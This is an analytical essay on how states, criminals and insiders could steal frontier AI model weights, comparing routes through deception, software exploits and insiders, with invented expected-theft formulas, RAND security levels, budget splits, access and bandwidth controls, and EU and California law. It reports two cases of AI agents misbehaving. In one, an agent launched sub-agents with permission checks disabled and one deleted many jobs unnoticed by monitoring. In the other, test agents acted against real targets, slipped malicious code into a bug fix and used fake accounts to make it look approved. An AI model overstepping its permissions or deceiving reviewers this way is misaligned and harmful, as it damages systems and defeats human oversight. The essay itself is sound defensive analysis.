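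Keeping the weights on machines that suppliers' business software can't reach avoids many of these problems. Cathedral's agents read messages about Anthropic's models, but a sales program doesn't need to connect to the servers that store the weights.

### How far the ranking could move

Verizon's third-party figure gives a rough idea of how much these cases could matter. In its data, about 4,400 breaches began with phishing or pretexting and 6,200 with an exploit. Even if every exploit involved a vendor's product, another 4,400 third-party breaches would have begun some other way.

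| How the other 4,400 third-party breaches began | Human-targeted | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| All by deceiving or recruiting people | 8,800 | 6,200 |
| Half and half | 6,600 | 8,400 |
| All through technical flaws | 4,400 | 10,600 |

Human-targeted attacks would overtake technical ones if they accounted for more than about 70 percent of the uncertain group. The group's actual effect on the comparison may be smaller, because some of its breaches are probably already counted as phishing. It may also be larger, because some of the exploited flaws were presumably in software the victims wrote themselves, which would leave more third-party breaches unexplained.

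For an AI lab, uncertainty about how attackers get into suppliers matters most when a supplier can reach the weights. A lab can keep its sales software away from the weights, but not a cloud company whose machines run its models. There are no public figures on how often attackers get into such companies by deceiving staff and how often by exploiting a technical flaw.

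## Estimating the likelier route for an AI lab

Exploited software flaws begin just under a third of ordinary breaches, but that figure doesn't give the chance that an AI lab will lose its weights to an exploit, or the share of weight thefts that would happen that way. Many of the attackers in breach reports want money, and many of their victims are small organisations. Someone who wants a leading model's weights is likely to be more patient, will face better defences, and will still have most of the work to do after getting in.

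### A formula for expected thefts

A better estimate follows the attack through all its steps. For each route, the number of thefts to expect in a year is

*expected thefts* = *attempts* × *chance of entry* × *chance of reaching the weights* × *chance of copying them out*

The probability of completing each step assumes that the attacker has completed the step before it. If the lab notices and stops an attacker, that counts as failing the step they had reached, so the formula doesn't need a separate term for detection.

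All the numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Route | Attempts a year | Chance of entry | Chance of reaching the weights | Chance of copying them out | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 20 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Exploits | 10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Insiders | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The total is 0.08 thefts a year, or about one every 12 years. Deception and insiders together account for three quarters of it.

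Attackers get into this imaginary lab six times a year through deception and four times through exploits, while insiders, who already have access, account for an average of one break-in every two years. A breach report would therefore attribute only 5 percent of the recorded break-ins to insiders, although they cause 38 percent of the expected thefts.

In this example, an insider's attempt has a 6 percent chance of success, compared with 0.2 percent for an attempt using an exploit and 0.15 percent for one using deception. But insiders try so rarely that they cause no more thefts than deception does.

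Deception and exploits have the same odds in the later steps of this estimate, because both leave an outsider with a foothold somewhere in the network. Comparing them therefore depends only on the number of attempts and the chance of entry, and breach reports roughly reflect the combination of the two by counting successful break-ins. Those reports are some help in comparing deception with exploits, but almost no help in comparing insiders with either, because that comparison depends on the later steps, which no public dataset covers for model weights.

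### How the ranking changes

Suppose the lab starts requiring security keys and makes its help desk harder to fool, which cuts deception's chance of entry from 0.3 to 0.03. Then suppose AI makes exploits easier, doubling the number of attempts to 20 and their chance of entry to 0.8.

| Route | At the start | After better login security | After exploits also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
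| Exploits | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Insiders | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.053 | 0.113 |

Insiders account for the largest share of expected thefts after the first change, but exploits overtake them after the second, reaching 71 percent. The total number of expected thefts also ends up higher than at the start, even though the lab's login security is ten times better.

The middle column is probably too optimistic. Attackers whose phone calls stop working won't keep making 20 a year, and some will try exploits or bribes instead. Better defenses in one row therefore tend to increase the number of attempts in the others.

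The formula also sorts thefts by how the attacker got in, which may not be the decisive step. If an attacker deceives an employee and then needs a zero-day to reach the weights, the formula counts the theft under deception, even though it required both.

### What RAND's experts scored

Expert judgement could fill some of the gaps in the data. For its 2024 report, RAND asked experts to score each of its 38 techniques from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each level of attacker. A score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation could use the technique successfully against an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1.

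The technique counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more techniques. Taking over a random company laptop with no useful permissions would not count.

These scores can't be used directly in the formula, because they combine the chance of entry with part of the chance of reaching the weights, and they are for a victim with weaker security than today's leading labs. Each score is also for a single operation, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success is higher when many attackers try. The scores for OC3 are especially hard to use because each reflects whichever attacker in that category is best at the technique, so a high score might apply to an insider or to a criminal gang.

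The experts gave similar answers about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting flaws and stealing logins, but very different ones about human intelligence operations, physical access and supply chains. They also agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Estimates of the human route are therefore least reliable for capable states, which have the most reason to want the weights.

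RAND's choice of experts may have contributed to this. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 20 worked in information security and only two specialised in insider threats. The group's agreement about the risk from insiders is more persuasive because it came from people who mostly work on software and networks.

RAND also gives reasons to think its scores are too low. Its experts could score only techniques they knew about, and capable states have often used new ones for years before anyone else discovered them. People also tend to judge an exploit by its price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop one for the Chrome browser, but a state that already has one can reuse it at very little cost.

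### Secrets leak more easily than weights

Support for the human route was much stronger in the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and considered them the greatest concern.

But the experts also considered several other techniques feasible for every attacker, including exploiting misconfigured systems, using exposed logins and tampering with software packages. These rely on the victim's carelessness, so even an unskilled attacker can use them. The ratings show that recruiting or fooling people takes little skill, but not that it works more often than these other techniques.

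The researchers combined experts' yes-or-no answers about feasibility and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score can therefore mean that nearly all of them thought a technique was possible, not that it usually succeeds.

The larger problem is that the study concerns algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpsed screen. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) puts the data needed to steal a lab's best recent secrets at about one kilobyte a month, and for its weights at two terabytes. Dean calls this a millionfold difference, but two terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte.

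Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six techniques to RAND's list of ways to steal weights, including getting employees to reveal information in conversation, looking over their shoulders and learning from people who have left the company. Most of these techniques carry far too little data to steal a model. RAND's standard also requires labs at SL2 or above to store weights only on servers, whereas insights end up in documents, messages and people's memories.

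Some of the result carries over. A foreign agency can bribe, threaten or plant an engineer who works on the servers just as it can a researcher who knows the training methods. But the engineer then has to get terabytes past whatever limits and alarms the lab has set up, while the researcher only has to describe the methods. In the formula, the 2026 ratings support a high chance of entry for the human route, but they provide much less evidence about the chance of copying the weights out.

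### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast is one of the few that give numbers for both insiders and security levels. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over most AI research and the United States and China race to stay ahead. By December 2026, OpenBrain, a fictional company representing the leading American lab, has reached SL3 for its eight terabytes of weights. About 2,000 employees can access its most valuable recent secrets, and 20 of them are leaking to China as spies or under coercion. China steals the weights in early 2027.

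The 20 compromised employees are 1 percent of those with access. Dean started from 0.5 percent in 2024 and assumed that the rate would rise as governments took more interest in AI. The starting rate is said to be roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important staff of the Manhattan Project.

Dean's rate is roughly 40 times even a generous estimate of the rate among American government staff with security clearances. That estimate assumes one new spy a year for every 21,000 staff, so if each spied for five years, about one in 4,200 would be active at any time. Neither comparison fits an AI lab very well. The Manhattan Project was a top target for Soviet intelligence, as leading labs may now be for China, while most cleared staff do work that no foreign agency would make a priority.

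The difference matters a great deal in the invented example, which assumed half an insider attempt a year. If 2,000 employees turned at the generous rate for cleared staff, there would be about 0.1 attempts and 0.006 expected thefts a year. If all 20 of Dean's compromised employees tried to take the weights in one year, there would be 1.2 expected thefts. The second figure is too high, because many people who know a lab's secrets can't reach its weights, and a useful spy may have orders not to risk exposure. Even so, the possible range is about 200-fold, wide enough that insiders could be either a much likelier route than exploits or a much less likely one.

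Dean also reports polls of people who attended AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. In January 2025, about ten respondents gave a 51 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after careful selection. That implies about 0.36 percent per person, roughly a third of Dean's rate for late 2026. Both groups were small, and people who choose to spend a day on AI security may worry about it more than other specialists do.

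Dean's forecast of the labs' security has held up well so far. Outside assessments in December 2026 put the leading labs close to SL3, as Dean expected. Dean also expected the main step towards SL3 to be limiting fast connections out of data centres, and Anthropic now lists such limits among its protections.

AI has probably improved at hacking faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that in December 2026 the best model would be able to do half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy test network suggest a higher level of ability, although nobody has published how long a human team would need on that network.

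The theft isn't predicted to happen until early 2027. A lack of reports after that date wouldn't show that the prediction was wrong, since Dean's respondents gave only a 47 percent chance that the American government would learn of such a theft within a month.

### How well defended the labs are

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026) summarises the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) writes that the same reviews placed both companies below SL3.

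Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks of their models.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't see how a company has configured its servers or who can read the weights. But it doesn't show that the rating is too low, since an outside assessor could miss a forgotten copy of the weights just as easily as a strong protection.

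Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, according to a security commentator's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders and states that chain together new zero-days as out of scope, and says no leading developer can currently stop them.

The exclusion of insiders matters for the rating because a lab that can keep out gangs but not sophisticated insiders would fall somewhat short of SL3. Anthropic's safety policy has used "sophisticated" for the insiders best placed to steal the weights, those who have lasting access to the systems that process them or can request temporary access.

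The report lists ten protections, several of which match terms in the formula. Hardware security keys lower the chance that an attacker gets in by deception. Dividing the network and requiring a second person to approve access make the weights harder to reach, and limits on outgoing data make them harder to copy out. The public version omits caveats about six of the ten protections and doesn't identify the six, so outsiders can't tell which protections are weaker than they look.

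One incident in the report shows how an insider, or an AI agent working for one, could go unnoticed. An employee whose use of AI wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the deletions, not from its monitoring. An agent that had quietly copied data would have left no such sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all uses of those computers.

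Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining skill faster than defences are improving. Its efforts to stop distillation and check customers' identities make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, which raises the number of attempts on every route in the formula.

SL3 also gives less protection than it may seem to against the attackers it is meant to stop. Dean defines it as a 95 percent chance of withstanding a single OC3 attempt. The chance of withstanding ten independent attempts is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a lab that catches one attacker can fix the weakness before the next one arrives, but a lab that many gangs want to rob can't rely on a 95 percent chance of withstanding them all.

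### The case for people

Even a lab that tightly limits access needs someone to run the servers that hold the weights, and that person is already past most of the barriers. AI can help fix flaws in a lab's software, but no tool removes the debts, loyalties or threats to relatives that make employees vulnerable. As the software becomes more secure, staff account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

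States with large intelligence services already know how to recruit people, and companies say these states are doing so. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about threats from states, says foreign powers target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from this concern, but the labs seem to share it, since they have been hiring former intelligence officers.

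An agency that tries to recruit a researcher runs a serious risk that the researcher will report it. If it approaches ten researchers and each has a 30 percent chance of telling the company or the FBI, the chance that nobody does is 0.7^10, or under 3 percent. A careful agency would spend months choosing one or two people, so it gets few attempts. Even a researcher who agrees to help may need a colleague's approval to copy the weights and a way round the limits on outgoing data.

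### The case for software

Technical attacks, by contrast, have the advantage that a foreign hacker loses little when one fails. The hacker doesn't go to prison and can keep trying from abroad until an attack works. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that attackers who use AI can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

Three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, used Claude to get into OpenAI's systems in September 2026, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were taking part in a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). A foreign agency could assign a hundred people to the same task and wouldn't have to tell OpenAI what it found.

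The size of the weights also favours exploits in one way. Weights have to leave through a network or on a storage device, and software enforces most of the controls on both, including limits on outgoing data and the requirement for a second approval. An attacker who knew of the right flaw could disable these controls without anyone's cooperation.

The weakness in this argument is that an attacker who gets in still has to get the weights. Hacktron reached internal systems, which completes only the entry step. The simulated networks that AI models have beaten also had no defenders.

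### Why a capable state would combine them

RAND's experts describe techniques one at a time, but an attacker can use a different one at each barrier. Suppose a lab has two barriers, its login system and the isolated network that holds the weights. These chances are again invented.

| Method | Getting past the login system | Getting into the isolated network | Both barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception only | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
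| Exploits only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Deception, then an exploit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The combined attack is three times as likely to succeed as exploits alone and five times as likely as deception alone. It requires both hackers and recruiters. RAND's OC4 and OC5 attackers have both, as well as eight techniques that are probably infeasible for anyone below OC4.

Combining human-targeted and technical attacks can also defeat the rule that two people must approve any copying. Attackers might avoid the high risk of recruiting two researchers who work together by recruiting one and exploiting a flaw in the approval software to supply the second signature. The insider can also tell the hackers which approval software the lab uses, so they don't have to search for it and risk setting off alarms.

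Ordinary people have already combined the human and technical routes at Anthropic. Contractors at firms that label Anthropic's training data found a flaw through their jobs and exploited it to get a key to models outside their assigned work. This may be the same episode as the online group's use of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

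AI models can combine the routes too. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, giving models internet access and removing the usual safeguards. In ten runs, according to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a public software project. It hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it from one false account and used another to make the change look approved. The agent had picked the wrong project, but it combined programming and deception without a human planning the attack.

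Combining routes adds risk for the attacker, because more people know about the operation and a mistake in one part can expose the rest. An attacker who can steal the weights with exploits alone has good reason not to involve an insider who might confess. Combining routes therefore makes the most sense against labs whose defences can defeat either route alone.

### Which route each attacker would use

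The table gives an estimate for each type of attacker, assuming a lab close to SL3 that already uses security keys. The estimates are based on indirect evidence, since nobody has a record of weight thefts to check them against.

| Attacker | Likeliest decisive step in a theft of weights | Chance that one serious attempt succeeds | Confidence in the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals (up to OC3) | Technical, by a small margin | Low | Low |
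| Rival companies | Human | Very low | Fairly high |
| Ordinary state operations (OC4) | Mixed; technical if they use only one | Moderate | Low |
| Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Mixed | High | Moderate |

Criminals will probably keep deceiving people to get into labs' business systems, because phone calls cost little and stolen customer records can be held for ransom. The weights are harder to reach this way at a lab with security keys and tight access limits. An OC3 operation has at most $1 million, so a bribe might tempt a contractor but won't tempt many researchers who hold millions in company stock. Exploits are getting cheaper every few months, but deception would be the likelier route at a lab that still accepts login codes from employees' phones.

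A rival company is likely to want a lab's methods more than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give the thief one working model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Using the method requires enough computing power and skilled staff, which serious rivals have. They can also learn much of the method legally by hiring the lab's researchers, and can imitate the finished model through distillation. Running a competitor's stolen weights would expose a company to ruinous lawsuits for little extra benefit. If such a theft did happen, the thief would most likely be an employee taking files to a new job. A company working for its government could use the government's methods, so it should be assessed as a state attacker.

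RAND estimates that each of the most capable states can run more than 100 operations of ordinary size a year, so one of them could attack a leading lab repeatedly without making it a national priority. Repeated attempts favour exploits over recruits, because an agency can prepare exploits in advance and use them on many targets, but has to find recruits one at a time. Breach data also weakly suggests that spies rely on exploits more than other attackers do. But an agency that had an insider available would use them, and one that could get a login with a phone call would have little reason to use a zero-day. The attack is therefore more likely to be mixed than purely technical.

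A top-priority operation has the time and money to place several engineers at a lab while its hackers collect flaws in the software that guards the weights. Against a lab near SL3, it could probably succeed by more than one route, and would choose the one least likely to be noticed.

If labs approached SL5, theft would more often depend on human-targeted attacks. When a model is kept on a network cut off from the internet, a hacker abroad, even with many zero-days, would still need someone to carry a device in or the weights out, though infected equipment from a supplier might sometimes work instead. Labs can't isolate most commercial models this way because customers have to reach them over the internet, but a lab could isolate its most capable model if it kept that model for its own research.

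## How to divide a security budget between the routes

A lab should spend each additional dollar where it removes the most risk. That may not be on the most likely route, which may already be well defended or expensive to defend any further. Attackers also adapt, so if a lab strengthens only one route, they may switch to another. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Anthropic similarly writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals last updated in October 2026, that security is about "the strength of the weakest link".

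### Splitting money between two routes

Suppose an attacker has a 60 percent chance of stealing a lab's weights through people and a 30 percent chance through software, and always picks the route with the better chance. The lab has two units of money. If it spends *x* on the human route and *y* on the technical route, with *x* + *y* = 2, the chances fall to 0.6e^(−*x*) and 0.3e^(−*y*). Under these invented curves, each unit cuts the remaining chance on its route by 63 percent.

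| How the lab spends its two units | Chance through people | Chance through software | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the human route | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All on the technical route | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| One unit on each | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.35 on human, 0.65 on technical | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| All on a control that works equally well on both | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

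The human route starts out twice as likely to succeed, but spending the whole budget on defending it leaves the attacker a 30 percent chance through software. If the lab buys only separate defences, it does best by making the two routes equally likely to succeed. Setting 0.6e^(−*x*) equal to 0.3e^(−(2 − *x*)), where *x* is the amount spent on the human route, gives *x* = 1 + ½ ln 2, or about 1.35.

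A control that works on both routes cuts the attacker's best chance to 8 percent, about half the chance that remains under the best split. It would still beat that split if it were only about 70 percent as effective per dollar.

The lab can also combine the two approaches. If the shared control is 70 percent as effective per dollar as a control on one route, the lab should first spend 0.69 on the human route, which brings it level with the technical route at 30 percent, and then spend the remaining 1.31 on the shared control. The attacker's chance is then 12 percent, compared with 15 percent if the lab buys only the shared control. Once the routes are level, the shared control is the better purchase if it is more than half as effective per dollar as a single-route control, because the lab would have to split spending on single-route controls between the two routes.

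Attackers' ability to switch routes also affects how much to spend on a route that is expensive to defend. If money works only half as well against technical attacks, the best split becomes 1.13 for the human route and 0.87 for the technical route, so the technical route gets more than before even though each dollar achieves less. If attackers couldn't switch, and equal numbers used each route, the technical route should get only 0.41. Real attackers fall between these two cases, since a large intelligence agency can change its approach more easily than a gang with no recruiters.

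### How large the budget should be

Companies can set the total budget using the model in Gordon and Loeb's 2002 paper, *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Under the model, a company should keep spending on security until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage it would cause.

If a lab has a 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen this year, and the theft would cost it $1 billion, its expected loss is $100 million. If every $20 million spent on security cuts the remaining chance of theft by 63 percent, the lab should spend about $32 million, which would leave a 2 percent chance.

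With curves of this shape, the best budget never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb suggested that this limit might hold for every reasonable curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* disproved this with an example in which the best budget reaches 50 percent.

The model's larger weakness for AI is that it counts only the company's own losses. Suppose the theft in the example would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, perhaps because the thief uses the stolen AI model to attack hospitals. Counting that harm, the lab should spend about $93 million, which would leave a roughly 0.1 percent chance of theft. A lab that counts only its own losses would spend about a third of that amount and leave the risk 21 times as high.

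The model also assumes that protection improves smoothly with spending, but many controls don't work that way. For example, a half-built approval system gives a lab no protection.

### Fewer people and a second approval

Four controls come close to the shared control in the example. A lab can reduce the number of people with access to the weights, require two people to approve access, offer interfaces that never release a full copy, and limit outgoing data. Whether a thief gets in by deception, by an exploit or by being hired, they must still reach the weights and copy them out, and these controls make those steps harder.

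RAND's benchmark for SL3 lists the measures RAND thinks a system at that level needs, including limits on who can access the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts what comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Permissions must expire, and no outside service may have access.

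Giving fewer people access to the weights leaves a spy fewer people to recruit and makes a randomly stolen login less likely to be useful. It also slows research, since anyone without access has to ask someone who has it to run an experiment, or use a weaker model. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the added security justifies the delay. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The limit fails if a lab counts only researchers and forgets the administrators who can grant access.

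Two-person approval protects against a single bribed engineer or hijacked account. Under the system Anthropic described in a May 2025 report on its safeguards, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which soon expires.

Each request takes little time to approve, but the total can be large. If 40 researchers make five requests a day and each request takes five minutes to approve, the lab spends almost 17 hours of staff time a day on approvals. An approver who sees 200 honest requests a day may start approving them without reading the reasons.

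An intruder who controls two employees' computers can supply both approvals. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that guards the weights, so an intruder can't propose and approve a change overnight. Emergency overrides are another weakness, and in its 2025 report Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do.

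### Interfaces that never release a full copy

Most people who work with a model need to use its weights but not to read them, so a lab can give them a set of approved functions without direct access to the weights. Customers send text and receive text. Researchers who want to train the model further can send numbers through it and receive the results, along with the corrections that training requires. Security staff have to check each function carefully, because a researcher could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a function that returns a single weight.

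Some researchers need to run their own code. RAND suggests letting them run it on a server that restricts its output, with a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 167 years to remove two terabytes, and 50 working together would need 40 months.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of it, in which case the 50 researchers could remove it within four months. Their quotas also add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of a two-terabyte model, while RAND suggests a total limit of 1 percent a year for this kind of server. Under that limit, each account could have only about 33 megabytes a month.

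RAND suggests a room with an isolated network for the most flexible work. Researchers can do anything they like with the weights there, but guards stop anyone from carrying electronic devices in or out. This arrangement is expensive and hard to extend to many people, and its security depends on how well the guards search everyone at the door.

Restricted interfaces especially burden safety research. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying what happens inside them (interpretability) read the weights directly. A lab would have to rebuild these tools or make researchers work in the isolated room.

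RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is valuable. With this technique, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only approved code there. This would stop both a dishonest administrator and an intruder who had taken over the rest of the machine. In 2024, the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against physical tampering with the chip.

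### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. The last column below shows the case where the thief needs only a quarter of the data, for example because storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 leaves a model that still performs well.

| Outgoing limit | Two terabytes | A quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
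| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 571 years | 143 years |

RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as a possible limit on data leaving a server where researchers run their own code. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits in 2025. It expects them eventually to make undetected theft very difficult, even if attackers have compromised much of its other security. Setting the limits also forced it to learn where data was leaving its systems.

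A bandwidth limit only gives the lab more time to detect a theft, so it helps only if someone is monitoring for one. The espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data had a median age of 122 days when they were discovered. In that time, a thief limited to one megabit per second could take two thirds of a two-terabyte file, or all of a version compressed to a quarter of the size.

Limiting how much data can leave a site mainly affects customers, because the model's answers leave through the same connections. For SL4, RAND proposes that a protected site send out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 billion tokens at four bytes each. This averages roughly 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a few dozen people at a time. A popular service would need a much higher limit or many separate sites.

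This may be why the idea caused what RAND calls "heated debate". Some experts thought limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from walking out with a storage device, and they don't protect a spare copy of the weights on an unrestricted server. An intruder may also switch off a limit that depends on software, so RAND's SL4 benchmark requires hardware to enforce the limit, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster than the limit allows.

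### What the labs say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail. When it announced the 2025 safeguards, it said it used more than 100 security controls, covering an attack from first entry to extraction of the weights. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. RAND's SL3 benchmark is at least 5 percent of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger.

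According to its roadmap, Anthropic postponed a project on extremely secure research environments in May 2026 so that the people involved could help with a broad programme of smaller improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027. This fits its argument about weak links, since one very secure environment is of little use if the weights are also stored in less secure ones.

By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of the secure environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much they would slow its staff. It has not published the result. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

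Outsiders disagree about how binding these plans are. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic has committed to at least maintaining its existing protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the items on the roadmap are goals, not commitments. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic has promised not to fall below its current protections but has only said that it hopes to improve them.

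OpenAI appears to have changed course more abruptly. Five people told Reuters that employees had warned its leaders and board for years about weak security, as AsiaOne reported in November 2026. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. One source said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

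OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. But moving so many engineers at once suggests that its managers thought the existing effort was too small.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels on RAND's scale, but these don't show how the company divides its security budget. Company frameworks are generally vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many of the documents contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave the decision to the company. The scores measure written promises about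 all kinds of risk management, so a company with a poor score could still have good security.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent money on people who know how spies work. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

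Closed-off offices are a sensible defense against hidden recorders, but they add little protection for weights stored on servers elsewhere. The former intelligence officers may do more to prevent weight theft if they focus on the few employees who can copy a model.

### Whether security costs too much speed

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. The argument has some force, because waiting for approvals, rebuilding tools and working in isolated rooms all take time, and a rival that skips these steps may release a better model first.

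Labs do accept delays for other kinds of safety. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model because it was worried about misuse and about the model taking unauthorised actions such as hacking, not about theft. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a pause in the release and limits on employees' use of the model, while *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (SecurityWeek, 2026) describes a delay in training of at least six weeks.

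People who want more security can reply that theft destroys the lead that speed is meant to provide. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and strong security would slow its research by 10 percent. Over a year, the slowdown would take about 1.2 months off its lead, while a theft would erase all six. With these invented figures, the security is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft that year by more than 20 percentage points.

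The same calculation is less favourable when the lab compares itself with a domestic competitor. The lab loses 1.2 months to a company that didn't slow down, and that company may suffer just as much if a foreign state steals the lab's model. Each lab therefore has a reason to leave security to the others.

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, called this a tragedy of the commons. He thought companies' own incentives might take them to SL3 or even SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's entire budget, though he said the guess was not well calibrated. The figure of 5 percent of staff working on security suggests that companies now spend far less than that.

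Jeffrey also pointed out that a thief is unlikely to be careful with a stolen model. A lab may have detailed plans for using a powerful model safely, but a rival that feels enough pressure to steal it may ignore them. A lab that neglects security to move faster could therefore lose its model to the people least likely to handle it responsibly.

### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and California cover both insiders and intruders, but let companies decide how to divide their spending. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

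Under the code, a company must define which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The recommended measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and limits on how many people have unrestricted access. The company must report any theft of the weights within five days of learning about it.

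California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers must also report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might never hear of a theft by a spy who used the model quietly.

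The maximum fine is small compared with the cost of strong security. Bad publicity is probably a better incentive, but it depends on somebody discovering and disclosing the theft.

### What needs government help

A lab can introduce all four shared controls without a government's help, but it needs a government to check job applicants against secret intelligence files, find out which employees a foreign agency has approached, and arrest the recruiter. A government may also know about hacking methods that no company has seen.

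RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its benchmark for SL5 includes protection equal to that given to top-secret material, mathematical checks of important hardware, and personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material. Jeffrey favoured a partnership in which the government provides money and expertise and companies provide their knowledge of AI.

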